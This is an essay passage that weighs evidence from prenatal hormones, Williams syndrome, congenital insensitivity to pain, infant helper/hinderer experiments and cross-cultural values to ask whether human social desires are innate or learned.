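Sexual attraction seems to depend on hormones before birth, not on the chromosomes themselves. *Sexuality and fertility desire in a large cohort of individuals* covers people who have male chromosomes but whose bodies developed atypically. Most of those living as women are attracted to men, but exceptions are more common in conditions that involve androgens before birth.

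Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) provide the opposite comparison, because their adrenal glands produce too much androgen. Androgen acts directly on developing nerve cells, according to *Sexual Orientation in Individuals With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Daae, Feragen and colleagues, 2020). *Severe impact of late diagnosis of congenital adrenal hyperplasia on gender identity* reports that studies have found 3% to 20% of women with CAH are homosexual, compared with 2.1% of women in a survey of 28 countries, and 3.4% to 37% are bisexual, compared with 7.2%. Most women with CAH are still attracted to men, so the hormones influence sexual orientation but don't determine it. High androgen levels after birth may also contribute in some cases.

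These findings are the best evidence in people for an innate influence on what somebody wants, rather than how much they want it. They count against a version of the crude-reward view in which the only social rewards are general ones such as smiles and touch. But they can be explained without an innate concept of a woman. A circuit in the hypothalamus could respond to a few of the shapes, voices or smells that distinguish the sexes, as Tooby and colleagues suggested, and hormones before birth could determine which of these a person finds attractive. Learning could explain the rest, including how the attraction becomes attached to one particular woman.

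### Williams syndrome

About one baby in 10,000 is born with Williams syndrome. The cause is a missing copy of a stretch of roughly 26 genes on chromosome 7. Most people with the syndrome have learning difficulties, and many are very anxious about things like loud noises. But they are strikingly friendly. Toddlers gaze at faces for unusually long periods, and older children walk up to strangers and start conversations.

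In 2004 Teresa Doyle, Ursula Bellugi and colleagues asked parents about 64 children with Williams syndrome, 31 with Down syndrome and 27 without either condition. The children with Williams syndrome were the most sociable, especially with strangers, and the difference was present from an early age. Learning difficulties alone are unlikely to explain it, because children with Down syndrome have them too.

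People with an extra copy of the same stretch of DNA tend towards the opposite pattern and are prone to social anxiety and separation anxiety. One gene in this stretch, *GTF2I*, seems to be involved. In 2009 Li Dai and colleagues described a girl who was missing one copy of many of the genes usually deleted in Williams syndrome but had both copies of *GTF2I*, and she did not show the typical friendliness towards strangers. Variants in the same region may also have helped to make dogs friendlier than wolves, although the 2017 study that suggested this compared only 18 dogs with 10 wolves.

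The missing genes seem to change the strength of existing social responses rather than make people care about a new kind of thing. They make almost any person attractive to approach, including people whom most children would avoid. The reason is less certain, but company might be more rewarding or strangers less frightening. In 2005 Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned 13 people with Williams syndrome and 13 without it. In those with the syndrome, the amygdala responded less to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes without people. That would fit a weakening of the default fear in Byrnes's sketch of children and strangers. Some researchers think that people with the syndrome have the usual impulse to approach others but less ability to restrain it.

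An experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. If company is more rewarding for people with Williams syndrome, they should work harder than others to see a smile from someone they know well. If they only lack a fear of strangers, they should differ from other people mainly in how they behave with strangers.

In 2019 Boaz Barak, Guoping Feng and colleagues deleted the mouse version of *GTF2I* only in excitatory neurons of the forebrain, and the mice became unusually sociable. The deletion also reduced the insulation around nerve fibres, and a drug that restored the insulation made the mice's social behaviour more normal. The neurons that lost the gene lie mostly in the cortex and hippocampus, which belong to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. So a gene can change how sociable an animal is without acting directly on the hypothalamus, perhaps by changing how the forebrain learns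 or how quickly its signals travel.

Many people with Williams syndrome are eager to meet others but find it hard to keep friends, although sociability and lasting friendships usually go together. Similarly, in Kohl and colleagues' mice, the urge to reach a pup was separable from treating it gently.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, usually because of a mutation that stops pain signals from reaching the brain. They burn and cut themselves without noticing. Byrnes's theory is that we read other people's feelings through detectors trained on our own. In people who have never felt pain, the detectors for pain never received a teaching signal, so their reactions to other people's pain can be used to test the theory.

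Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 such patients in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006). The patients knew as well as other people how much injuries described in words would hurt, and they were about as good at recognising pain from faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain, they rated the pain lower than other people did and found the videos less upsetting. The patients' ratings varied a lot, and those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave higher ratings. Among people who could feel pain, the ratings weren't related to empathy.

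In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 patients and 13 other people while they looked at pictures of painful situations and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, responded normally in the patients. But these regions respond to many kinds of important events, so normal activity in them does not mean that the patients shared the victim's pain.

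The patients were not indifferent to other people's pain, so the strictest version of the idea, that people can care about another's pain only through a detector trained on their own, is wrong. But Byrnes's circuit needs only a general signal of displeasure, and the patients have felt fear, disgust and grief. They have presumably also grimaced and cried, so they could learn that a twisted face goes with feeling bad. They could not learn in the same way that a hand caught in a door feels bad. This version of the theory therefore predicts the normal reaction to faces, and the weaker reaction to injuries without a face, that Danziger found.

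Other explanations are possible. An innate circuit might respond mainly to the look of a pained face, which the patients can see. Or their parents may have taught them which injuries hurt and how to behave when somebody is injured. That would explain their ratings, but would not so easily explain why some of them found the clips upsetting.

Measuring automatic reactions, such as sweating and changes in heart rate, would help rule out polite or well-taught answers. Byrnes's theory predicts that patients will react weakly to a silent injury even if they know exactly how much it hurts. If their reactions were normal, something else would have to be training the detectors.

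### Babies and helpful puppets

An innate reaction to an abstract social situation would be better evidence for concept-scanning than anything from the rare conditions. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported what looked like such a reaction. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes, the Climber, try and fail to get up a hill. Then either a Helper pushed it up from below or a Hinderer pushed it down from above. When the researchers offered the babies both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. Babies also preferred the Helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to the Hinderer.

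Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that the Climber bounced happily at the top of the hill only in the Helper's scene. In their own experiments, babies chose whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that babies needed to see what the Climber wanted. They preferred the Helper when the Climber's eyes pointed up the hill, but bouncing alone did not produce the preference.

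Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a related experiment in which one puppet helped another open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the Helper, but neither repetition found this preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

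The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat well-known infant studies together. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, published the results in late 2024 as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies and could use the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The Helper was chosen by 49% of the babies who saw a Climber with a goal, while 56% of those who saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

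Michael Frank, a co-author, discussed the result in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). He thought the original finding could have been a false positive, but that the new videos might also have been unsuitable, for instance because they moved too fast. A study with one set of videos tests only those videos, however many babies take part. He admitted that blaming the videos was uncomfortable, since many experts had designed them together to bring out the effect. He praised Hamlin for leading the work to its end even though it called some of her earlier findings into question.

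Hamlin has since reported a positive result in much younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of looping videos to 90 five-day-old newborns. The characters were plain grey balls. In one experiment, a ball either approached another ball or moved away from it. In two others, a ball pushed a struggling ball either up or down a slope. The table shows how long the babies looked at each video.

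| Videos | Newborns | Looked at the friendly act | Looked at the unfriendly act | Babies who looked longer at the friendly act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoidance | 18 | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 18 | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 |
| Helping or hindering | 18 | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 18 | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated | 18 | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 |

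In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin emphasised how little social experience such babies have. It is hard to see how a five-day-old could have learned the difference between helping and hindering, but the babies may not have recognised help at all. Both balls move up the slope in the helping video, while in the hindering video one tries to go up and the other pushes it down. A preference for things that move the same way would produce the same result, and would disappear when one ball is lifeless and doesn't move by itself. Geraci and colleagues accept that infants' reactions may be social without being moral, and that babies may simply favour characters who align themselves with others.

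The groups were also small. In the first helping experiment, the preference appeared only in the first of two trials. The repeat experiment had no lifeless ball for comparison because the lead researcher had changed universities and could no longer test newborns. Newborns can also look at something without caring about it.

It would be odd if newborns favoured helpers and ten-month-olds did not. Both results could be right if the newborns' preference is a temporary bias in attention, like their tracking of face-like patterns, which fades in the second month. One of the results could also be wrong. Hamlin discusses the conflict in *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast *It's Innate*, and says she has recently struggled to reproduce classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

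For now, the hill experiment is not good evidence that babies have an innate concept of helping. If other laboratories replicate the newborn result, the most likely explanation is that newborns respond to a cue in the way things move. Researchers could test this by showing newborns a ball that helps by moving down instead of up, for example by pulling a lever that lifts the struggling ball.

### Values that recur across cultures

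Anthropologists have found considerable agreement across societies about what people ought to do. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 passages describing whether people considered such behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly because it showed they feared no one.

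People in different countries also rank abstract values in a similar order. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54. In most countries, the teachers and students put kindness to those close to them at or near the top and power over others at or near the bottom.

These are patterns in what people praise, which may differ from what they want for its own sake. People everywhere have reason to praise cooperation, since everybody benefits from helpful neighbours. Societies that praised theft and cowardice might also have died out before anthropologists could study them. So an innate target, an innate cue and ordinary learning could each produce the same agreement.

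Bailey and colleagues also found no convincing sign that the share of people attracted mainly to their own sex differs much between societies or historical periods. The share is below 5% of adults in most Western surveys, and data from other cultures fit that figure. This regularity is harder to attribute to teaching, because attitudes have ranged from acceptance to the death penalty. If social rewards and punishments determined whom people desired, the share should have varied too.

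Behaviour towards strangers, by contrast, differs widely between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. Offers were higher in societies where people cooperated more outside the family and traded more in markets. An innate circuit might still make people responsive to fairness, but it does not fix how much they offer an anonymous partner.

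The founders of the Israeli kibbutzim also used communal nurseries to try to weaken the traditional family and change how people felt about those closest to them. In most kibbutzim, children slept apart from their parents and spent only a few hours a day with them. The parents had often chosen this way of life, and their neighbours approved of it. Many mothers nevertheless wanted their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping. Money and the wish for privacy contributed, so the change cannot be credited to parental attachment alone. But that attachment had survived decades of teaching and social reward against it, as one would expect if daily contact with a baby provides cues that do not depend on what a community admires.
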